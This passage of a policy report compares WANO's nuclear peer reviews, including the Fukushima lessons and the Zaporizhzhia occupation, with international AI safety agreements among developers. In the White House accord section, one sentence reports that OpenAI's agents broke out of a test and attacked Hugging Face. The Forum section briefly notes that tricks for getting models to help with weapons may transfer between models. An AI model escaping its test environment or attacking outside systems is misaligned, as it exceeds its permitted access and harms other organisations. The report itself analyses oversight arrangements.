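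Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve, because an idle reactor earns nothing while its owner still pays staff and lenders. American plants have cut the average length of a refuelling shutdown by a factor of three since the 1990s. NEI argues that reliability and safety go together, citing NRC risk models in which fewer disruptions and more reliable equipment reduced the risk of core damage by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants. This is good evidence that reliability reduces the risks included in the models, but weaker evidence about hazards that a plant's owner has underestimated, as happened at Fukushima.

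The average could also have improved because the worst plants closed. NEI calculated the NRC's indicators since 2000 with and without the plants that later shut down, and found only minimal differences. So retirements don't explain much of the recent American trend. The comparison doesn't cover plants that closed before 2000 or plants in other countries.

### What would isolate the effect of peer review

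A convincing study would compare plants that had hosted a review with similar plants still waiting for one. WANO's early years were well suited to this, because plants hosted their first reviews at different times between 1992 and 2009. A researcher could have checked whether shutdowns and radiation dose fell faster after a plant's first review than at plants still waiting. The main difficulty would have been that early reviews were voluntary. Managers who volunteered early may have been the most determined to improve, and their plants might have got better anyway.

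WANO could still use its past review reports and its indicators to check which plants improved after a review and which did not. It has already searched those reports for early signs of trouble. Outsiders would need access to the reports, which are confidential.

Comparing a plant's record before and after a review would be misleading. If a plant that usually has one unplanned shutdown a year has four in a bad year, and WANO sends extra help, it will probably have fewer the next year even if the help achieves nothing, because four was unusual. WANO's quarterly monitoring worsens this problem by directing help to plants whose results have just declined. A fairer test would compare plants that barely qualified for extra help with plants that narrowly missed it.

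### Why accident counts cannot settle the question

WANO most wants to prevent severe accidents, but they are too rare to show whether it has succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that one severe accident occurs for every 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors, if there were 450 of them, would then have about 1.6 severe accidents in 35 years on average (450 × 35 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.8 if peer review halved the rate.

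If accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing none in those 35 years is about 21% at the original rate and 45% at the halved rate. So even a record with no accidents would be only about twice as likely if the reviews had halved the risk than if they had not changed it.

One severe accident has occurred since WANO's founding, at Fukushima. The chance of exactly one is about 33% at the original rate and 36% at the halved rate, so the record is almost useless for choosing between them. The result also depends on how accidents are counted. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and Felgate titled a slide in his 2012 lecture "Three (Five?) Major Core-Damaging Accidents in 32 Years". Counting the three reactors separately would make the halved rate look much less likely, but they were on the same site and the same wave hit them, so they were not independent accidents.

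Researchers would need roughly 200,000 reactor-years of data to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the accident rate at the usual 5% significance level, even if they knew the original rate exactly. Collecting that much data from 450 reactors would take more than 440 years.

Less serious events, such as the 2003 fuel damage at Paks, the plant that hosted WANO's first review, are more common and so more useful statistically. But WANO encourages its members to report more of these events. If peer review makes a plant more open, its number of reported events could rise while the plant becomes safer. Automatic shutdowns are harder to hide, so counts of them are more reliable, but most are far from a severe accident.

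### What WANO had reviewed at TEPCO

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on Japan's east coast. The water disabled almost all the safety equipment. Without power to cool them, reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down and released large amounts of radioactive material.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) says the company was a WANO member and hosted regular peer reviews. TEPCO had also received visits from the IAEA's OSARTs and from JANTI, a Japanese industry body. The World Nuclear Association says WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once by the end of 2009, which must include Fukushima Daiichi. WANO doesn't publish its reports, so outsiders cannot check whether a reviewer there ever mentioned flooding.

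Before the accident, WANO's reviews concentrated on operations and did not cover a plant's design or location. The height of the waves that Fukushima Daiichi could withstand depended on both, so a review team that examined it would have gone beyond its main task.

TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it adopted a new method from Japan's civil engineering society and increased the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. It raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. In July 2002, a government research body concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast, including near Fukushima. In a trial calculation on that basis in 2008, TEPCO's staff estimated waves of up to 15.7 metres.

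Managers considered a sea wall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen. They doubted the tsunami estimate and in June 2009 asked the engineering society to study it. In August 2010, TEPCO's staff started a working group on tsunami protection because one of them feared the society would take too long to answer. The company reported the tsunami calculation to Japan's nuclear regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). A visiting team of operators would have been unlikely to hear about it unless they asked directly.

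TEPCO had other internal evidence. In 2006 a trainee at its headquarters worked out what progressively higher tsunamis would do to one of the plant's reactors and suggested countermeasures. TEPCO thought some of them still looked effective after the accident, but nobody had considered them seriously at the time. A review team whose job included flood protection could have asked for work of this kind.

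### The warnings from other plants

WANO's limited scope doesn't explain everything that went wrong. One of WANO's main purposes was to help operators learn from events at other plants, and TEPCO later identified three such events that it should have learned more from.

In December 1999 a flood at Blayais in France entered the buildings of three reactors and caused a loss of power. TEPCO asked why the flood wall had failed and checked that Japanese plants were designed for harsher conditions. It didn't consider how easily a flood could cut off all of a plant's power, or what the French did afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment says that European countries greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events after Blayais, and that Japanese operators knew about the incident.

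In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power, and its emergency generators failed to start. TEPCO concluded that this was very unlikely at its own plants because it maintained them properly. In December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. The flooding was rated at the lowest level of the international scale for nuclear events because it did no other damage, so TEPCO paid it little attention, though it did start a long-term study of waterproofing pump motors.

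TEPCO looked at each event's cause, found a reason why it didn't apply and looked no further. Its staff were reluctant to find lessons because new equipment would cost money and make more work. The company also feared that admitting a weakness would help people who were suing to cancel reactor licences, or lead to a long shutdown. The other Japanese utilities shared at least some of these worries, since their federation had strongly opposed making severe accident measures a legal requirement, so reviewers from those companies may not have found TEPCO's attitude strange.

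WANO also failed to bring TEPCO some important American practices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to keep reactors cool after large fires and explosions. During the accident, TEPCO's workers had to improvise similar measures, such as pumping in water from fire engines and connecting temporary batteries. TEPCO says it never received this information through WANO, despite WANO's regular reviews. TEPCO's staff had visited American plants without noticing the preparations. The NRC had issued its order under security rules, which may explain why operators did not discuss it more freely with foreign colleagues.

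TEPCO concluded that its underlying mistake was assuming its plants were already safe enough. Its managers had treated the share of time that reactors were running as a major business priority. This is a serious problem for using capability factors as evidence of safety, because a company can score well on them while failing to prepare for an unlikely event that would destroy the plant.

### What WANO's leaders conceded

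According to the World Nuclear Association, WANO said publicly that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted to "gaps" in its activities. In his 2012 lecture, George Felgate, WANO's managing director, said the organization had concentrated on preventing accidents and given less attention to limiting the damage after one begins. He added that the industry had not made full use of operating experience, and asked his students to discuss the question "Did WANO fail?"

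WANO's public position is fair about the sea wall, because its members had never asked it to review one. But the members themselves chose what the reviews covered, and the flood at Blayais had shown more than a decade earlier that flooding could cut a plant's power. WANO's system for sharing experience was meant to get companies like TEPCO to act on such events, and it didn't work well enough at TEPCO.

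### The Post-Fukushima Commission

WANO set up a commission in April 2011 to decide what it should change. Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation, who later became WANO's chairman, led the commission. Its 14 members were current and former executives from 12 countries, including Vladimir Asmolov of Russia's Rosenergoatom, Yuriy Nedashkovsky of Ukraine's nuclear operator and Gao Ligang of the Chinese company CGNPC. Two were Japanese, but neither came from TEPCO. The commission met four times and sent a delegation to meet TEPCO's managers, according to NucNet's *One Year On* (2012).

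The commission made five recommendations, which the governing board and then the members approved in October 2011. WANO divided the work into 12 projects.

| Recommendation | What WANO changed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the scope | Added emergency preparedness, severe accident management, on-site fuel storage and some aspects of design | Most of it in use by 2018, but severe accident criteria still missing from the main review standard |
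| Plan a worldwide response to emergencies | Defined WANO's own role in an emergency and began sending chief executives early reports on events | Early reports in use by 2018 |
| Make reviews more credible | Shortened the interval from six years to four, added a rating and required reviews of headquarters | All in use by 2018 |
| Improve visibility and openness | Gave the public more general information and shared more among members | New public website in June 2018 |
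| Make the regions more consistent | Began internal assessments of each regional centre and the London office | First round by 2013, repeated every four years |

WANO (2019) records all 12 projects as completed. Members agreed on the reforms within eight months of the accident, but carrying them out took most of the decade.

The change in frequency was larger than it looks, because WANO had made peer reviews compulsory only in the mid-2000s. Counting follow-up visits, outside reviewers would now come to each plant about every two years. To staff these visits, WANO planned to increase its workforce from 0.3 to 0.8 people per reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association, although members' fees would still be only about 5% of what a typical utility spent on insurance. With about 450 reactors, that meant an increase from roughly 135 people to 360. WANO's published staff numbers for London,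 Shanghai, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo now add up to more than 420, so it has passed the target even without counting Moscow.

WANO also opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 to review new plants before they started up, because many of the reactors under construction were in Asia. It expected more than ten such reviews in 2013. The office closed in November 2019, as WANO was setting up its branch in Shanghai.

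The emergency reports are short accounts of a newsworthy event, its cause and its importance. They let other chief executives judge whether the same thing could happen at their plants and answer questions from their governments or the press. WANO covered the technical lessons in three Significant Operating Experience Reports issued in 2011, on the damage from the earthquake and tsunami, the cooling of used fuel, and a long loss of power. Felgate said WANO sent its members an analysis of the plants' answers and had review teams check the results on site. Those checks matter because TEPCO had already shown how easily a company could read about an event and decide it didn't apply.

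Openness changed least. WANO now explains itself better to the public and shares more among its members, but it still keeps its reports and ratings confidential. Some members disclose a little more about their own reviews. After WANO reviewed its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in May and June 2026, TEPCO announced that the review was the plant's eighth and that the discussions had covered the safety of work on site, but it did not publish the findings.

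### Would a review catch the same problem today?

Even after the reforms, WANO's reviewers check how a plant maintains its safety features but don't judge the design, according to Nuclear Plant Journal. A team could therefore find a watertight door in poor repair without questioning the wave height it was built for, and it might not tell a company that its sea wall was too low.

The IAEA does more in this area. Since Fukushima, it has offered missions that review a plant's site and design against natural hazards, according to the World Nuclear Association. The missions are a service to member states, so a country confident in its own estimates may never ask for one.

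WANO's attention to severe accidents is probably the more useful reform, because it doesn't depend on predicting which disaster will happen. TEPCO concluded that the same preparations could have helped against a tsunami or a terrorist attack, since either could leave a plant without power or cooling for a long time. Reviewers don't need to know how high the water will rise to ask whether the plant has portable pumps and batteries, where it keeps them and whether the night shift can connect them. If TEPCO's reviewers had asked those questions before 2011 and the company had acted on the answers, workers would have had a better chance of cooling the reactors after the tsunami flooded the plant.

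## How did WANO hold together after Russia invaded Ukraine?

WANO kept both its Russian and Ukrainian members after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian operators moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, the Moscow centre stayed open, and WANO avoided publicly blaming either side. But it could do very little at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russian forces seized in March 2022 and still hold. There is no public record of a WANO review there since.

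### Ukraine had already arranged to leave Moscow

Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's working nuclear plants, had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. The membership made technical sense because all of Energoatom's reactors are of Russian design. It became politically awkward in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine.

In February 2017 the Paris and Moscow centres jointly reviewed the Rivne plant in western Ukraine. According to World Nuclear News, two centres had never shared a review before. In October 2019 Energoatom agreed that the Paris centre would carry out all reviews of its plants from 2022. The chairmen of both centres signed the memorandum, which suggests that the Moscow centre accepted the move. The conflict with Russia was probably one reason for the change, though the announcement gave none.

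Until then, Russian reviewers could still visit. A team from Hungary, Russia, Armenia, Iran and Ukraine finished a two-week review at Zaporizhzhia in late May, apparently in 2021, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The team examined areas including operations, repairs and emergency preparedness, and Energoatom said the plant had shown them "full openness". Russian troops attacked the plant less than a year later. No public evidence suggests that anyone misused what the reviewers had learned, but an operator that expected an attack would have had good reason to keep Russian reviewers out.

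### The seizure and the move to Paris

Russian forces took the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion. On 4 March, Zaporizhzhia became the first operating civil nuclear plant to come under armed attack, according to the timeline in World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*. A projectile set fire to a training building, but the reactors were unharmed and released no radiation. Two days later, Ukraine's regulator said the plant's managers needed the Russian commander's approval for everything they did, including technical work.

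Petro Kotin, the head of Energoatom, raised the attack with the Paris centre's governing board. He accused President Putin of ordering "nuclear terrorism" and asked WANO's leaders to help stop it, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism*. In a longer extract published by Espreso, he said the soldiers had fired on the plant because Russia's leaders told them to, not because they were unaware of the danger. WANO's methods were designed for operators who make mistakes or don't know about better practice, so they were of little use here.

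On 31 March 2022 WANO's main governing board approved Energoatom's request to transfer the company and all its plants to the Paris centre, as Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported. The transfer covered the Rivne, Khmelnytskyi, South Ukraine and Zaporizhzhia plants, which have 15 reactors in total. Russian troops had held the Zaporizhzhia plant for almost four weeks by then. Energoatom did not say in its announcement how the Moscow centre's representatives on the board voted.

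The Chernobyl plant, which no longer generates electricity and is separate from Energoatom, moved to WANO's Paris centre a few months later. It received formal approval on 6 July 2022 and explained its decision five days later in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (Chornobyl NPP, 2022). The plant considered it impossible to stay with the Moscow centre after the invasion and the seizure of its site. It also complained that the centre had never issued a statement condemning Russia's actions, and called this "the last argument" for asking London to end the relationship. But the plant wanted to remain in WANO for the support and experience of other operators.

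WANO's regional structure let the Ukrainian operators cut their ties with an office in Moscow and still keep their membership, including their access to event reports. If WANO had had only one centre, they would have had to keep dealing with it or leave the association.

### Self-assessment at the other Ukrainian plants

The move gave Ukraine a new reviewer, but Energoatom's *The SUNPP completes self-assessment using WANO methodology* (2025) reports that the pandemic and then the war had kept foreign experts from visiting the country's plants for full reviews. In 2025 Energoatom began assessing the plants itself, starting with South Ukraine.

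The assessment team was made up of specialists from other Ukrainian plants and experienced reviewers on secondment from the Paris centre. It used the centre's method and WANO's written performance objectives. The team noted 15 good practices and prepared a report for Paris, though Energoatom's announcement described no weaknesses. The company planned similar assessments at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne by the end of the year.

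Energoatom kept the method but lost much of the independence that makes a peer review useful. The team's leader, Oleksandr Ostapovets, was the company's own director for safety and an acting member of its board. He called the exercise "teamwork" and said it was not a review in the classical sense. Staff in Paris can check whether the report is thorough, but they can't easily tell what the team overlooked or chose to leave out.

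### What WANO did about Zaporizhzhia

WANO first responded with two public statements, neither of which named Russia. In the first, it endorsed seven IAEA principles for nuclear safety in wartime, including that plants need a secure power supply and that staff must be free to make decisions without undue pressure. In the second, it said it was "extremely concerned" about Zaporizhzhia and supported a protection zone around the plant and an end to the shelling.

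By the time WANO's members met in Prague in October 2022, Russian forces had detained the Zaporizhzhia plant's Ukrainian director general, Ihor Murashov, on 1 October, and Putin had issued a decree four days later transferring the plant to Russian control. WANO's board passed a resolution promising to support the plant and not to let any member's power station become isolated from the industry. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said that under normal conditions he would schedule a peer review immediately, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. But WANO could not send a team until it was sure its people would be safe.

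The board updated the resolution at its next general meeting, in Abu Dhabi. By then there was also fighting near the Kursk plant in Russia, after Ukrainian troops crossed the border in August 2024. WANO's *Written resolution of World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2024) promised "focused support" to both Zaporizhzhia and Kursk, within the association's competence and mandate. It described military activity near nuclear plants as a direct violation of the IAEA's principles but did not say who was responsible. It also urged all members to check that their plants were ready for military conflict.

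WANO's regional boards had approved the 2022 resolution along with the main board, so the text had to be acceptable to the Russian operator, Rosenergoatom, as well as to Energoatom. This probably explains its careful wording. The World Nuclear Association and several national and European nuclear societies said in *Global Nuclear Community calls for immediate IAEA access to Zaporizhzhia* that the Russian forces occupying the site "must withdraw", and asked both sides to stop military activity nearby. These bodies could be more direct because, unlike WANO, they do not need Russian plant managers to let their engineers into control rooms.

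WANO has almost certainly not reviewed Zaporizhzhia since Russia seized the plant. On WANO's usual four-year cycle, the next full review would have been due in about 2025. In January 2026 Yuri Chernichuk, the plant's Russian-installed director, told the Russian state news agency TASS that the plant was not taking part in WANO. He called this the association's "political decision" and said he was taking steps to resume full cooperation. He was defending Russia's control of the plant, so he had reason to blame WANO, but no obvious reason to deny a review that had happened. WANO may have given some help in private, for example through the IAEA, but the plant seems to have become isolated in much the way WANO had promised in its resolutions to prevent.

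Even if the fighting stopped, WANO would have to decide who could host a review at Zaporizhzhia. The plant came under the Paris centre as one of Energoatom's plants, but Energoatom doesn't control it. Rosenergoatom founded the company that runs it, according to TASS. The Russian managers could refuse to admit a team invited by Energoatom. If WANO accepted an invitation from the Russian-founded company instead, it would be treating that company as the plant's operator. WANO's resolutions call for operators to be able to work safely, but don't specify which company that means at Zaporizhzhia.

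IAEA inspectors reached the Zaporizhzhia plant on 1 September 2022, after months of negotiations, and the agency has had staff at all of Ukraine's nuclear plants since January 2023. It could negotiate with Russia and Ukraine because both are members. It has also arranged local ceasefires so that engineers could repair Zaporizhzhia's power lines. WANO supported this work but had no similar standing with governments or their armies.

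### Other organisations suspended Russia

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), by contrast, suspended Russia, which had joined in 2013. The NEA is a Paris-based agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and governments use the agency to exchange information about nuclear power. The OECD's ruling body decided on the suspension on 11 April 2022, and it took effect on 11 May, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*.

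The EUR Association, through which European utilities try to influence the design of future nuclear plants, suspended Rosenergoatom until further notice. It said this was consistent with decisions by authorities and regulators. An association of operators could therefore suspend a Russian company, but WANO chose not to do so.

WANO kept the Moscow centre open, and the centre continued its reviews. Russian and Chinese experts spent a week checking how Russia's floating plant had acted on the recommendations from its 2022 review, according to Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Rosenergoatom.

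The NEA and the EUR Association had less to lose than WANO did. The NEA lost a participant in technical discussions, and the European utilities could still write their requirements for new reactors. If WANO had suspended its Moscow centre, it would have risked losing contact with plants that were already running.

The NEA's suspension of Russia was also incomplete. The NEA provides the secretariat for another forum, in which national regulators cooperate on reviewing new reactor designs. Darya Dolzikova and Jack Watling report in RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence* (2025) that a deputy chairman of the Russian regulator became the forum's chair in January 2022 and still held the post when they wrote, about three years after the suspension.

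### Was WANO right to stay neutral?

The case for neutrality is that suspending Russia's operators would have ended WANO's access to their plants without closing any of them. Russia runs many reactors and is the leading exporter of new ones. José Gago, WANO's chairman, told World Nuclear News in 2025 that plant staff needed protection from "political noise" so they could concentrate on safety.

Some evidence suggests that neutrality preserved this access. The Moscow centre's 2026 team at Akkuyu still included reviewers from three NATO members: Bulgaria, Slovakia and the United States. But access is only useful if the hosts are candid, and because WANO's reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Russian operators have become less open since the invasion. It is also unclear whether Russia would have ended all cooperation if WANO had criticised it more directly.

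Ukraine argues that Russia should not keep its normal place in nuclear safety bodies while it occupies a nuclear plant. Denys Shmyhal, Ukraine's energy minister, made this argument in January 2026 when he asked the IAEA to suspend Russia from its Board of Governors. He argued that no country should help to govern the agency while it was deliberately putting nuclear safety at risk (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026)). The Chernobyl plant made a narrower public complaint about WANO, objecting to the Moscow centre's silence.

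Rosatom's role at Zaporizhzhia makes the Ukrainian case stronger and hard to dismiss as merely political, because one WANO member has helped to take over another member's plant. In April 2022 the IAEA reported about ten Rosatom staff at the plant and warned that senior ones could interfere with decisions there. Two campaign groups, Truth Hounds and Greenpeace Ukraine, later accused Rosatom of complicity in the detention and torture of the plant's workers, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's Rosatom complicit in war crimes, report alleges*. The head of Rosenergoatom, which founded the company now running the plant, sits on WANO's main governing board.

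Ukraine also worries that ordinary safety procedures could make the occupation look legitimate. When Russia's regulator licensed one of the Zaporizhzhia reactors in December 2025, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2025) called the licence void and "yet another attempt to legitimize the occupation". Russia has also reported on the plant under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A WANO review hosted by the Russian-installed managers could also make the occupation look legitimate, whatever the reviewers found.

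WANO seems to have avoided that outcome so far. It transferred Zaporizhzhia to its Paris centre along with the rest of Energoatom, and by January 2026 the plant's Russian-installed management was still outside the association. Chernichuk's complaint suggests that this made WANO look less neutral in Russia. But WANO could not stay neutral on this question, because it had to treat the plant as belonging to one company or the other.

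The argument for reviewing Russian plants is stronger than the argument for saying nothing about Rosatom. Dolzikova and Watling similarly think Russia should remain in nuclear safety forums, but that other countries should reconsider its leadership roles. They don't discuss WANO, but WANO could have applied the same idea by keeping the Moscow centre open while asking Rosenergoatom's head to leave the main board for as long as the occupation lasted. Rosatom might have pulled its plants out in response, and WANO's leaders may have thought the risk too great.

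### The limits of peer review at an occupied plant

By 2026 the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant needed much more than a peer review. ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European nuclear regulators, said in their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026) that the plant was in no condition to return to normal operation. They cited shortages of cooling water, qualified staff and spare parts, as well as overdue maintenance and an unreliable power supply. They said the plant should restart only under Ukrainian control, after troops and mines had been removed and its safety fully reassessed. Even European regulators were not unanimous, as one ENSREG member did not endorse the statement.

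The IAEA and the Ukrainian Nuclear Society disagree about whether the plant has enough qualified staff. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that it had enough people for reactors in cold shutdown, when they produce no power but still need some cooling. The society replied in July that the number of licensed specialists had fallen from 159 before the occupation to 22, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian industry group challenges Grossi's assessment of staffing crisis*. The society added that outsiders did not know how many Russian staff worked there or how well qualified they were. A WANO team could help settle the disagreement by interviewing the staff and watching crews on a simulator, if people working under an occupying army felt able to speak freely.

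A review team could also give useful advice on coping without outside power, as WANO has done since Fukushima, but it could not prevent the outages. When reviewers record an area for improvement, they assume that the plant's managers want to correct it and have the authority to do so. The most urgent weakness at Zaporizhzhia is the power supply, and the managers there cannot repair a line under fire or order either army to stop shooting. Pressure from other chief executives works no better, because the political and military leaders who can end the danger don't belong to WANO.

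On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. It relied on emergency diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). To save fuel, staff turned off the heating on site and ran the cooling pumps only when necessary. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days, and began trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire.

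## Which bodies and agreements already link AI developers across borders?

AI developers have made several sets of joint promises since 2023, some to governments and some only to one another. Most let each company check its own work or choose who checks it. The table compares the six that developers have joined or are planning. Governments have also begun arrangements among themselves, which this section covers later.

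| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members must do | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | American developers | Share research and warnings | No inspectors | No public penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, including one Chinese and one French | Publish a safety framework and set limits on risk | Mainly each company | No penalty |
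| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 17 Chinese companies at first | Test models and maintain safety teams | Mainly each company | No known penalty |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six American companies | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor | The auditor and a committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six governments and ten companies, none Chinese | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms and share warnings | National authorities and independent evaluators | No penalty |
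| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Follow standards for testing and incident reports | Probably certified outside auditors | Not yet decided in public |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. All six companies are American. The Forum is a non-profit that publishes guidance on subjects such as model testing and safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

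This agreement is AI developers' closest equivalent to WANO's event reports. If one company discovers a trick that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, the same trick may well work on its rivals' models, and a quick warning lets those rivals fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. But the Forum has no review teams to check whether a member has acted on a warning. An AI company could explain away a competitor's report, as TEPCO did with reports of the floods at Blayais and Madras.

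### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the Forum's members want a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing organisation that would examine the strongest models before companies released them. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need talented staff and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

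Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the plan, said the body was tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

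The authority had probably not launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator describes it as already running, but better-sourced reports describe only a plan.

The companies' model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law requires most firms that trade with the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

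The Standards Authority would be structured like FINRA, but without a similar law, a developer could leave it and keep selling its models. INPO is also private, but insurers and the NRC back it. The companies have not said who would play that role for AI. It would help if large customers or insurers required the authority's approval, but there is no sign yet that they will.

According to Stan, the authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. These auditors would be paid to judge whether a company meets a standard, whereas WANO's peer reviewers mostly come from other operators and take what they see back to their own plants. Using auditors would avoid showing one developer's work to another developer's staff, which is probably part of the appeal to competing companies, but developers would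 learn much less from each other.

Smaller developers have reason to worry about who sets the standards. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails, and that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". WANO largely avoided this problem because nearly every operator joined at the start. If three companies write the AI standards before inviting the others, a Chinese or European developer would be joining an organisation that its competitors had set up, on terms they had chosen.

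### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, and the French one was Mistral. The American signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Other signatories came from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

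Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its models and to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. Each company was to explain all this in a published safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

These promises were fairly demanding, but nobody was responsible for enforcing them. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Neither Zhipu nor Mistral was among them. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline, and no team visited late companies to ask why they were late. A WANO regional centre might make such a visit to a plant that had stopped reporting events.

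Relations between the governments also got worse. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the United States restricted exports to the company. However, the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) still cites the commitments as groundwork.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

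The accord at first left open when the companies would do these things. On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it now owns. The White House then announced dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will put its internal controls into practice.
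- **By 31 January 2027**, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place. An independent committee of its board should also "aim to" meet by then to review whether the company is complying.

The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that meets the deadlines will have someone outside its research teams asking whether a similar incident could happen.

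Hiring an auditor in December is an odd first step, though, because an auditor needs standards to measure a company against, and the minimum standards aren't due until the end of January. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether all six companies will use the same standards. If each writes its own, an auditor could give clean reports to two companies that take quite different levels of care, and nobody could use the reports to compare them. WANO's reviewers measure every plant against the same performance objectives, which is why a plant manager can learn from another plant's results.

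The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to regulators and can lose their licences. The White House announced no comparable check on AI auditors.

The board committee is closer to nuclear practice. At Peach Bottom, INPO eventually wrote to the board after its warnings to the chief executive failed. A board committee that hears regularly from an auditor might learn of such problems sooner. Still, the accord links American companies to their own government, not to anyone abroad.

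### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security brings American and European developers together, with several governments. President Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that about 50 people joined, many by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Six governments signed the declaration that came out of it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did ten companies, which the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists in full:

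- **American:** Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI
- **European:** Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia
- **Canadian:** Cohere
- **Japanese:** Sakana AI

Four civil society and research groups also signed, among them LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

No Chinese company signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments also did not join, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft therefore made promises to foreign governments under an agreement that their own government had not joined. Some of the ten companies are not frontier developers. Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models, and Synthesia makes software that generates videos with artificial presenters.

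The official lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that the leaders of those three countries attended the meeting but did not include them among the signatories. The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders attended, including France as host, so the Dutch government may have mistaken attendees for signatories. The three countries could also have joined afterwards, since the declaration is open to new endorsements. Neither possibility explains why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI.

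#### What the developers promised

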